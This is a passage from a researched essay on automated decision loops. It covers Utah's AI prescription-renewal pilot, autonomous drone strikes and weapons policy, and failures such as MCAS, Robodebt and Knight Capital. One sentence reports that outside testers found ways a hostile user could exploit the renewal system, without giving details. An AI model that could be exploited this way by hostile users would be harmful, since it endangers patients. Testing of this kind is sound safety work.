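The early phases are too small to detect rare errors. Suppose that one renewal in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, that each patient has one renewal, and that doctors recognise every mistake. Doctors would have about a 78 percent chance (0.999²⁵⁰) of finding no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, and about a 29 percent chance of finding none among all 1,250. A system with that error rate could therefore reach the third phase without a detected error, and the monthly sample review would then catch at most one dangerous renewal in ten.

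Results for the first five months are encouraging but not conclusive. According to Fierce Healthcare, the system recommended renewal for 72 percent of requests, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When a doctor asked for more information instead, a second doctor looked at the case, and in 97 percent of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. As described, the second review could only raise the score, because nobody rechecked the approvals. The doctors also worked with Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. Of the other 28 percent of requests, which the system did not approve, the doctors considered 31 percent overly cautious, and a founder of the company said it could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well be sensible, but the doctors have not checked the less cautious version.

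The American College of Physicians objected in a joint letter that agreement with doctors does not by itself show that the tool is safe to use independently. I think this is right, particularly when the doctors see only what the AI has collected. If the AI fails to ask about a fainting spell, the doctors may agree with it and be equally wrong.

The main medical dispute is over the quality of the information. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the pilot only after it had started, urged the state in April to suspend it. The board argued that a clinician must reassess the patient before each refill, because otherwise the patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes much of this. Pharmacy records show what a patient collected but lack blood-test results, blood pressure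 readings and notes from a recent hospital stay. The office acknowledges that such information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats.

The office argues that ordinary renewals are often no better. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. Patients who run out of medicine also come to harm. The comparison is fair, but it is weakened because the list of about 190 drugs is not as safe as the office suggests. The memorandum states that the list excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, but proposes that patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list, have a recent blood test on file. It also proposes removing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and adding questions about bleeding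 for patients on blood thinners. The office chose to encourage patients to share their medical records, but not to require it.

The agreement doesn't fully settle liability. It makes Doctronic responsible for its operations, preserves an injured patient's right to sue and protects the state's agencies from the cost of claims. The state also promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled. Yet the company's terms of service disclaimed malpractice liability and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for the AI. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts have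 not yet worked out whether the company bears the same responsibility as a doctor.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the company would have to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next phase. This answers the complaint about current practice but leaves the objection to the plan unaddressed. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found ways a hostile user might exploit the system. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, though the company told AP in July that it expected to fully automate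 refills soon (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

Utah has since gone further with other companies. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state kept the Doctronic pilot but dropped two drugs from it. In October, the state also let Nolla Health's software write new prescriptions for eight acne treatments applied to the skin. Doctors check prescriptions for the first 100 patients beforehand, those for the next 400 weekly afterwards, and then at least 10 percent each month. A doctor chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews. A second renewal service, August AI, starts with about 148 drugs. Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI's terms include clearer liability provisions and an outside evaluation. The company also needs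 written approval before it reduces human oversight, which is a better rule than reducing oversight after a fixed number of patients.

### What the working loops have in common

Four conditions seem to favour full automation: a narrow task, fast and measurable feedback, limits on what the machine can do, and a safe state to fall back to. Google's cooling system, with its five-minute readings and its old controller in reserve, met all four. If these conditions explain why some loops can run without a person, at least some of them should be missing where a person is still needed. The table gives a rough judgement of which conditions each case above meets.

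| Task | Narrow task | Fast feedback | Bounded action | Safe fallback | Human link today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | Fairly, in a mapped area | Yes | Partly | Usually: stop | Only for some questions |
| Insulin between meals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: preset flow | None |
| Insulin at meals | Yes | Too slow for the food | Yes | Yes: preset flow | User announces the meal |
| Detecting retinal disease | Yes | No | Yes: a referral | Yes: refer the patient | None in the diagnosis |
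| Treating retinal disease | Less so | No | No | Partly | Specialist decides |
| Renewing a prescription | Yes | No | Mostly: same drug and dose | Yes: a doctor | Doctor approves |

Insulin is the most convincing comparison because the patient, sensor and pump are the same in both rows. Only the speed of the feedback relative to the disturbance changes, and that change brings the person back into the loop. Prescription renewal fits the same pattern. The task is narrow and the actions are limited, but signs of a failing kidney may take months to appear and may never reach Doctronic's records.

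Retinal diagnosis doesn't fit this pattern. It runs without a clinician even though its feedback is at least as slow, since a missed case may not come to light until the next year's test. But it had a good reference standard, because researchers could compare the software with a specialist reading centre before anyone relied on it. So the condition should probably be that people can measure mistakes, either quickly in use or reliably in advance. Utah can't yet do either. Its reference standard is the opinion of doctors, who sometimes disagree about the same renewal.

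The fallback can also be unsafe. Stopping is safe for a taxi in a quiet street but less so in a junction during a power cut, and Cruise's car did its worst damage while carrying out its fallback. Handing control to a person isn't always safer, either. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a professional society for regulatory specialists, suggests that a robot for eye surgery may be safer with the human out of the loop, because a surgeon may know too little about the device's state when intervening. An insulin user who is asleep is no better placed to intervene.

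Organisations do not always wait for the conditions to hold before they automate. Firms automated trading, and governments automated decisions about benefits, when some of the conditions were plainly missing.

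## How far have weapons gone towards attacking without a human decision?

Since the 1980s, armed forces have used weapons that choose their own targets, mostly to shoot down missiles and destroy radars. The 2026 reports describe drones attacking soldiers and a site in a city. These reports may well be right, but almost everything known about the attacks comes from one side in a war or from a man who makes such drones.

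### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Outlook India explains that the weapon compares what its sensors detect, such as heat, shape or speed, with a predefined target profile. The person who activates it knows what kind of thing it will attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) adds that she may not know which one, when or where. The definition doesn't require AI, and it also covers pressure mines, whose target profile is enough weight on the plate.

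Guns that defend warships at close range also meet the definition. The US Navy's Phalanx, in service since 1980, combines a radar with a rapid-fire gun. In automatic mode, it detects an incoming object, works out from the object's speed and course whether it threatens the ship, and opens fire. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, which leaves little time for a person to approve the shot. The crew decides when to switch the mode on and can stop the gun, so they are on the loop, but they don't approve each target. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing supervised defences of this kind.

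A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then crashes into it. Israel's Harpy, for example, searches for radars. Its users choose the area and the type of signal, and after launch it dives on a matching radar without human approval. The target profile is narrow, since few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar. But the Harpy detects only the signal, not the radar's surroundings, so it would attack even a radar on a hospital roof.

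Drones that finish an attack after losing their link are harder to classify. Often a pilot locks the software onto a vehicle on the screen, and the drone follows that vehicle even if jamming cuts the connection. A person has selected the target, so the weapon isn't autonomous under the ICRC's definition. It would be autonomous if the link failed before the pilot had picked a target and the drone then found one by itself. Semafor reported in June 2026 that drones in Ukraine could increasingly find targets by themselves when Russian jamming prevented direct control.

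| Weapon | What a person chooses | What the weapon chooses | Autonomous under the ICRC's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone locked on before its link fails | The vehicle | Its path to the vehicle | No |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | When to switch it on | Which incoming object to shoot | Yes, with a supervisor |
| Harpy | The area and the type of radar | Which radar to hit | Yes |
| Drone that searches after its link fails | The area and the target profile | Which target to hit | Yes |

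The same drone could appear in the first row or the last, depending on its software and on the moment when the jamming starts.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that an AI system on board had been guiding it. Its sources were Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage from this drone and similar ones. They believe operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and left the software to choose a target there, such as a propane tank, according to Meduza's summary of the newspaper's investigation, *NYT* (2026).

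If the drone's software chose a target, the drone missed it and killed three people the software had not chosen. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear a block of flats on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing aircraft. Investigators say that it had a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator, and that none of the half-dozen drones in its group was transmitting. They also found a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer made by the American chip company Nvidia. Its contents were not encrypted, so they could examine the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and the code, which they say showed the kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

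The missing antenna and the radio silence suggest that nobody could steer the drone or call it off. They don't show that software chose the target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates chosen by a person would be just as silent. The code is better evidence because it lists object types, which would be of little use to a drone that doesn't look for them. But the code shows only what the drone could do. A record of the flight would be needed to establish that the drone recognised a propane tank before it hit the wall, and the accounts of the investigation don't mention one.

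Outsiders have been able to check only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other Molniyas, largely intact, and Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the photographs were Jetson Orins. But the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, and Russia has not publicly confirmed that it uses autonomous targeting. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Interia's *Pierwszy taki atak w Ukrainie?* quotes Vadim Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, who described the drone more modestly as a pre-programmed tool that had learned in virtual reality to follow particular objects.

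Both descriptions could be true of the same machine, and Kushnikov's is a useful corrective. Software that recognises propane tanks does not interpret the laws of war, although Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) relays analysts' view that such attacks leave machines to do so. People decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and the victims would have been in danger whichever tank the drone had picked.

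Whether the weapon selected its own target is also debatable. A person selected the petrol station and the software selected a tank there, so the answer depends on which of them counts as the target. The ICRC's definition doesn't specify how small a target has to be. The US defence department's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that attacks "specific target groups" chosen by an operator, and a lawyer could argue that the tanks at one petrol station are such a group. That argument weakens as the area grows, and it fails for a drone that searches a stretch of the front line.

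### The ten Ukrainian drones

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described a search of that kind to New Scientist in June 2026. He said that a Ukrainian unit had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for targets and attacked them. The operators had no video and no way to intervene. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to about mid-2024.

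If this account is accurate, the drones were autonomous by any of the definitions above, but the evidence is weaker than for Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and that the victims were thought to include "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Nobody recorded the attacks, and in heavily contested territory other weapons could have caused the same damage. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* adds that Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test himself. He supplied the technology, so he has a commercial interest in its reputation, and his claim that everything the drones find "will be dead" sounds like a sales pitch. But he was describing something his government forbids, at a press event hosted by one of its embassies, which gives the claim some credibility.

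The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, the defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack and requires a person to identify and confirm the target. Danylo Polozhukhno, a major in a drone regiment that had no part in the test, said his unit always keeps an operator in the loop. But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system in Crimea against fuel stores and military equipment. The Crimea test may be compatible with the ban, which Tom's Hardware describes as a ban on targeting humans. Kokhanovskyy said officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax the ban.

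Even if he is right, the test may not have been the first of its kind. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish quadcopter, the Kargu-2, might have attacked autonomously in Libya, though nobody confirmed any deaths. In 2023 there were reports of Ukrainian drones finding and hitting vehicles without human help, with no reported deaths.

Future claims may be no easier to settle. As Small Wars Journal points out, a drone without a data link may leave no operator's log or video. It may also destroy its own computer when it explodes. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia were fortunate that several drones failed to detonate and that nobody had encrypted the modules. An army that wanted to hide what its software does could easily encrypt them.

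### What governments and a supplier allow

Directive 3000.09, the US defence department's policy on autonomy in weapons, does not require a person to approve each attack, though it is sometimes mistaken for a ban. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a US government paper of 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term. That judgement can be a decision about where, when and why to use the weapon, made with due care and within the law. For example, a captain exercises it by switching the Phalanx to automatic because missiles are approaching.

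The directive also requires the department to test such a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the department must test it again. Senior officials must approve any autonomous weapon the policy covers before formal development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review for an urgent military need. A recent law requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. The Cipher Brief notes that the policy allows supervised weapons for urgent defence, for example against a mass attack on a base.

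The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. An August 2026 article in Small Wars Journal treated the 2023 text as current and called for a memorandum specifying when commanders may take the human out of the loop, especially under jamming. That would be useful, because once the operator loses the link to the weapon, the only human judgement involved is what someone decided before launch.

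Some British officials propose dropping the rule that a person always chooses the target, but this is not yet policy. Other NATO countries are debating similar relaxations, according to Semafor. Since 2022, Britain's published policy has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That phrase is about as flexible as the American one, so dropping the stricter rule would bring Britain closer to Directive 3000.09 and would not necessarily require new wording.

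Anthropic and the US defence department disagreed over who may set such limits. The military was using the company's Claude models on classified networks and wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that the best current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. The department replied that it did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it would not let a supplier dictate the terms. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March, and the first court rulings were split between the two sides.

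A supplier of a general-purpose model can enforce a restriction if the customer depends on continued access to the model. The builders of Molniya drones don't depend on such access, so Anthropic's refusal had no bearing on drones like these. Nvidia's cheapest Jetson Orin module costs $249, and US export controls on data-centre AI chips do not cover it. Nvidia says that the modules are not available in Russia and not designed for military use, but that it cannot track them after sale. Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin to four families of Russian weapons.

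### Would autonomy spare lives?

The military case for autonomy starts with losses among drone operators. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week, and that front-line units have only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength. In the near term, Ukraine aims to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country. That would protect them without making the drones autonomous, but it works only while the radio link holds. Where jamming breaks the link, only drones that can find their own targets are usable.

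The humanitarian case for autonomous weapons depends on what a commander would do without them. If he cannot use piloted drones, he may shell a line of trees where he suspects there are tanks, and the shells will also hit the farmhouse next to it. A drone that attacks only objects shaped like tanks might spare the farmhouse. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that a machine can also hold its fire in doubtful cases because it does not need to protect itself, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* expects responsible governments to use autonomy to improve precision, intercept threats and reduce the risks to their own troops.

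These are claims about results, and there are hardly any public results to support them. Researchers could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Autonomous drones have no comparable public record of how often they hit the wrong thing, or comparison with piloted drones or artillery. Test results would also go out of date faster than they do for taxis, because the enemy tries to fool the drones. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Mistakes by a drone with no data link are also much harder to measure than those of the civilian systems that run well without a person.

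The legal objection is that a target profile describes what a target looks like but leaves out other facts that determine whether an attack is lawful. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. A soldier who is surrendering can look much like one who is about to shoot, but the law protects only the one surrendering. A lawful attack on a parked lorry may become unlawful when children walk past it on their way home from school.

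A commander can reply that he weighed all this before launch, as an artillery officer does. That reply is convincing for a small area and a few minutes, but less so as the drone searches longer and further, because the facts have more time to change and nobody is watching. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the size of the operating envelope. It barely applies to a gun firing at missiles over open sea, though even supervised air defences make fatal mistakes, as the Patriot system did in 2003. It is most serious when the weapon searches for people in a town.

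Other critics say that a machine should not choose which people to kill, even if it is more accurate. One academic called Kokhanovskyy's test a theft of human dignity. Shells and bombs already kill people whom nobody has looked at, so these critics have to explain why the drone's victims are worse off. A plausible answer is that the drone, unlike a shell, singles out a person, and no human has considered whether that person should die. This may persuade someone already inclined to agree, but probably not an officer who expects fewer deaths.

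Such an officer would find it harder to dismiss the danger that the weapons will spread. The UN human rights office warned before the Geneva conference that, without a prohibition, autonomous weapons that target people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to get. An army may be confident of its own tests and legal advice, but it cannot apply them to everyone who buys a $249 computer and copies the idea. Nor would the copying stop if that army alone held back, which is one reason to want an international agreement.

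Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* discusses future weapons that continue to learn after deployment. Approval would apply to a version of the software that no longer exists, and an enemy could feed the weapons misleading data. The article acknowledges that neither of the 2026 cases involved such a weapon.

### The negotiations in Geneva

In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, met in Geneva to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. The treaty has 128 members and already includes protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil and six other states proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument.

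According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Decisions require consensus, so any one of the three could block the proposal. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". Early on 21 November, the conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have.

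Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reports. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The ICRC's assessment seems more accurate, because the same states can withhold consensus again in 2028. Supporters of a treaty could pursue one in another forum. The month before, 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Governments tired of waiting for consensus banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 through separate treaties, but the United States and Russia joined neither.

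The content of any agreement matters as much as its legal force. The ICRC wants to prohibit weapons whose effects are unpredictable and weapons that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Under that proposal, the ten Ukrainian drones would be illegal and the Phalanx would remain lawful within limits. The Molniya's status is less certain. If its software was searching for propane tanks, it was targeting objects, and a ban on targeting people would not cover it even though it killed three people. A restriction on using autonomous weapons in towns might cover it. The much older rule against attacking civilian objects, which already binds Russia, might also apply, unless the petrol station was serving the Ukrainian army.

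## How do fully automated loops fail?

An automated loop can measure the world wrongly, choose the wrong action, or carry out the right action badly. Chin and colleagues list typical failures at each step, and most of them have occurred in the systems described so far.

| Step | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Distorted reading | Temperature sensors in a chiller plant stuck at one value |
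| Sense | Too little detail | The Harpy detects a radar's signal but not the building under it |
| Sense | Late reading | Glucose rises only some time after a meal begins |
| Sense | No reading | A patient's kidney test never reaches Utah's renewal software |
| Determine | Paralysis | Conflicting rules left a cooling program with no permitted action |
| Determine | Faulty processing | Cruise's software mistook the collision for a side impact |
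| Determine | Rigidity | Cruise's taxi then pulled over, as designed, with a woman beneath it |
| Act | No effect | A failed infusion set kept insulin from reaching the patient |
| Act | Wrong place | The drone in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall |

The same failure can be trivial in one machine and fatal in another. A stuck sensor in a chiller plant wastes only some electricity, because the control program has limits and can fall back on an old controller. But in 2018 and 2019, false readings from single sensors led to two airliner crashes.

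### A bad measurement becomes an action

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some steep manoeuvres they tend to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS read the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose. MCAS did this without the pilots' approval, and Boeing had not described the system in the pilots' manuals.

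The Boeing 737 MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down when the angle read too high, used only one of them on any flight. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots brought it back up. Five seconds after they stopped correcting, MCAS pushed it down again. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

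Feedback normally ends a correction. When the nose drops, the angle of attack falls, the reading falls with it and the software stops. Here the reading was always 21 degrees too high, so it stayed above the threshold even when the nose was pointing at the sea, and each new reading made the software push the nose down again.

Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the fault. Suppose each sensor gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 100,000, independently of the other. Software that relies on one sensor then acts on a false reading once in 100,000 flights. Software that acts only when both sensors agree does so at most once in 10 billion flights, because both must be wrong on the same flight. However, it also switches itself off on about one flight in 50,000, since a fault in either sensor is enough. That trade-off makes sense for MCAS, which an ordinary flight never needs, but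 it would be a poor one for brakes.

A system with three sensors can keep running when one is faulty because the other two outvote it, provided that the sensors fail independently. In November 2008, water froze in two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A320 near Perpignan, France. The two stuck sensors agreed, so the aircraft's computers rejected the third, which was correct. The crew were testing the low-speed protection that relied on these readings, and all seven people on board died in the crash.

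Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also acts only once each time the angle rises, and it can now move the stabiliser only as far as the pilots can counteract with the control column. The last two changes limit the damage from a false reading that the comparison misses.

### A wrong rule reaches everyone

Australia's Robodebt scheme had accurate income data and software that did what its designers intended, but the rule it applied was wrong. Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings, and the government can recover money from anyone who reports too little. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared these reports with the tax office's records, which covered much longer periods. Unless a recipient supplied other information that the department accepted, the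 software spread the recorded income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses his job, and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight from January to June. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. He truthfully reports no income while on the benefit, so he owes nothing. But the software averages his A$26,000 in earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income his benefit would have been A$50, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total.

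The error does not cancel out over many people, because most of them claim benefits when their earnings are low, and averaging moves income from higher-earning months into those months. Students are especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to an Austaxpolicy article by an expert who reported to the Royal Commission on the scheme.

The department had evidence of the problem before the launch. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand (Attorney-General's Department, *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report*, 2023). This figure doesn't show how large the differences were, but a method that almost never gives the right amount is unfit to be the only evidence of a debt. The same year, a lawyer in the Department of Social Services advised that debts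 calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not explicitly mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

Officials had previously used averaging only occasionally, usually when the recipient agreed that it matched their actual earnings. The scheme made averaging automatic. The plan was to conduct most cases online and to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" on the department's side, in the words of the Commission's report. By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, and recipients had to prove they did not owe the money.

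The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It collected less than that, wrongly taking A$721 million from about 381,000 people, or roughly A$1,900 each, according to SBS. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some people went without food and some took their own lives. The government refunded or cancelled the debts, and a first settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

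The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the department's use of averaging produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also described the software as "extremely rigid" and unable to depart from its defined actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* notes that Robodebt was not technically an AI system. A learning system trained on averaged debts could have repeated the mistake just as widely.

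A wrong rule can survive for years if nobody reports its results to the people who set it. In 2016 and 2017, a tribunal that hears benefit appeals overturned some of the debts that Robodebt had calculated by averaging, and on 8 March 2017 it concluded that averaging was an insufficient basis for a debt. The department did not appeal, and its manager of appeals took no steps to find out what the decision meant for the other cases, according to the Attorney-General's Department. Each successful appeal therefore corrected one debt but left the rule in place, and the department kept using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019.

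The Commission also found that officials withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. The people who could have corrected the rule were hiding the evidence against it, so the failure of feedback was much more than technical.

### A faulty program outruns the people watching it

Robodebt caused harm over four years, whereas Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

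Knight's order router filled each customer order, called the parent order, by sending smaller child orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg depended on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

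In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was about to start. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled orders carrying the flag correctly, but on the eighth those orders activated Power Peg.

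Without its counter, Power Peg had no feedback. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router, which kept sending child orders as fast as it could. The 212 parent orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. They left Knight with positions it had not meant to take. It had bought about $3.5 billion in some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion in others, and it lost the money getting rid of these positions.

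People were monitoring the system throughout. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails with the words "Power Peg disabled", but the emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, fell behind because of the volume of trading, and was not linked to the router, so it could not stop the orders. Knight also had no written procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

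The technology team therefore tried to repair the router while it was trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which caused incoming orders to activate Power Peg on those servers too. Trying a plausible repair and watching the result is sensible when a system does little harm each minute, but Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading. Stopping first and diagnosing afterwards would have been far cheaper, even if the pause had annoyed every customer. The losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

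### Gain and delay

A loop can also fail when the measurements are right, the rule is sensible and the program has no bugs. It can fail because of how strongly the controller reacts to an error (its gain) and how late the reaction takes effect (its delay).

Let *x*(*t*) be the error at step *t*, such as the number of degrees by which a room is too warm. At each step a controller removes *k* times the error, where *k* is the gain:

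*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t*) = (1 − *k*)·*x*(*t*)

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − *k*, so after *t* steps it is (1 − *k*)ᵗ times its original size. The error shrinks towards zero only if 1 − *k* is between −1 and 1, which means 0 < *k* < 2. With *k* = 0.5, an error of 100 becomes 50, then 25. With *k* = 1.2, the controller overshoots but still settles, as the error goes from 100 to −20, then 4, then −0.8. At *k* = 2, the error swings between 100 and −100 for ever, and above 2 the swings grow.

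Now suppose the controller receives its reading one step late. It corrects the present error by an amount suited to the previous one:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t*−1)

Substituting a trial solution *x*(*t*) = λᵗ gives λ² − λ + *k* = 0, and the error dies away only if both roots have a size below 1. For *k* between 0 and ¼, both roots are real numbers between 0 and 1, so the error shrinks without swinging. For larger *k*, the roots are complex numbers of equal size whose product is *k*, so each has size √*k*, which is below 1 only if *k* is. The delayed loop therefore settles only when 0 < *k* < 1.

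The controller with *k* = 1.2, which worked well with fresh readings, now fails. If the error is 100 and the previous reading was also 100, the next errors are −20, −140, −116, 52 and 191, and the swings keep growing. For a delay of *d* steps, the gain must stay below 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)), a limit that falls as the delay grows.

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain must be below | 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

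A second controller can have a similar effect. Suppose two firms each install a controller with *k* = 1.2 and no delay, and both act on the same error at the same time. Each subtracts 1.2 times the error, so together they subtract 2.4 times the error and leave −1.4 times the original error. An error of 100 becomes −140, then 196, then −274. Each controller is stable alone and would pass any test its owner ran on it alone, but the two are unstable together, and there may be nobody responsible for the combined system.

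A slow human can cause the delay. A program with a gain of *k* = 1.2 keeps the loop stable if it acts on each reading at once, but not if an operator takes one step to approve each correction, even when she approves only corrections that were right when the program proposed them. Removing her or lowering the gain below 1 would stabilize the loop, though a lower gain would make corrections slower. People learn to turn an unfamiliar shower tap a little at a time for the same reason. Pilots can cause growing swings like these when their corrections lag behind the aircraft's movements. In 1992 a prototype of the F-22 fighter struck a runway in California after such an oscillation.

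### The crash of 6 May 2010

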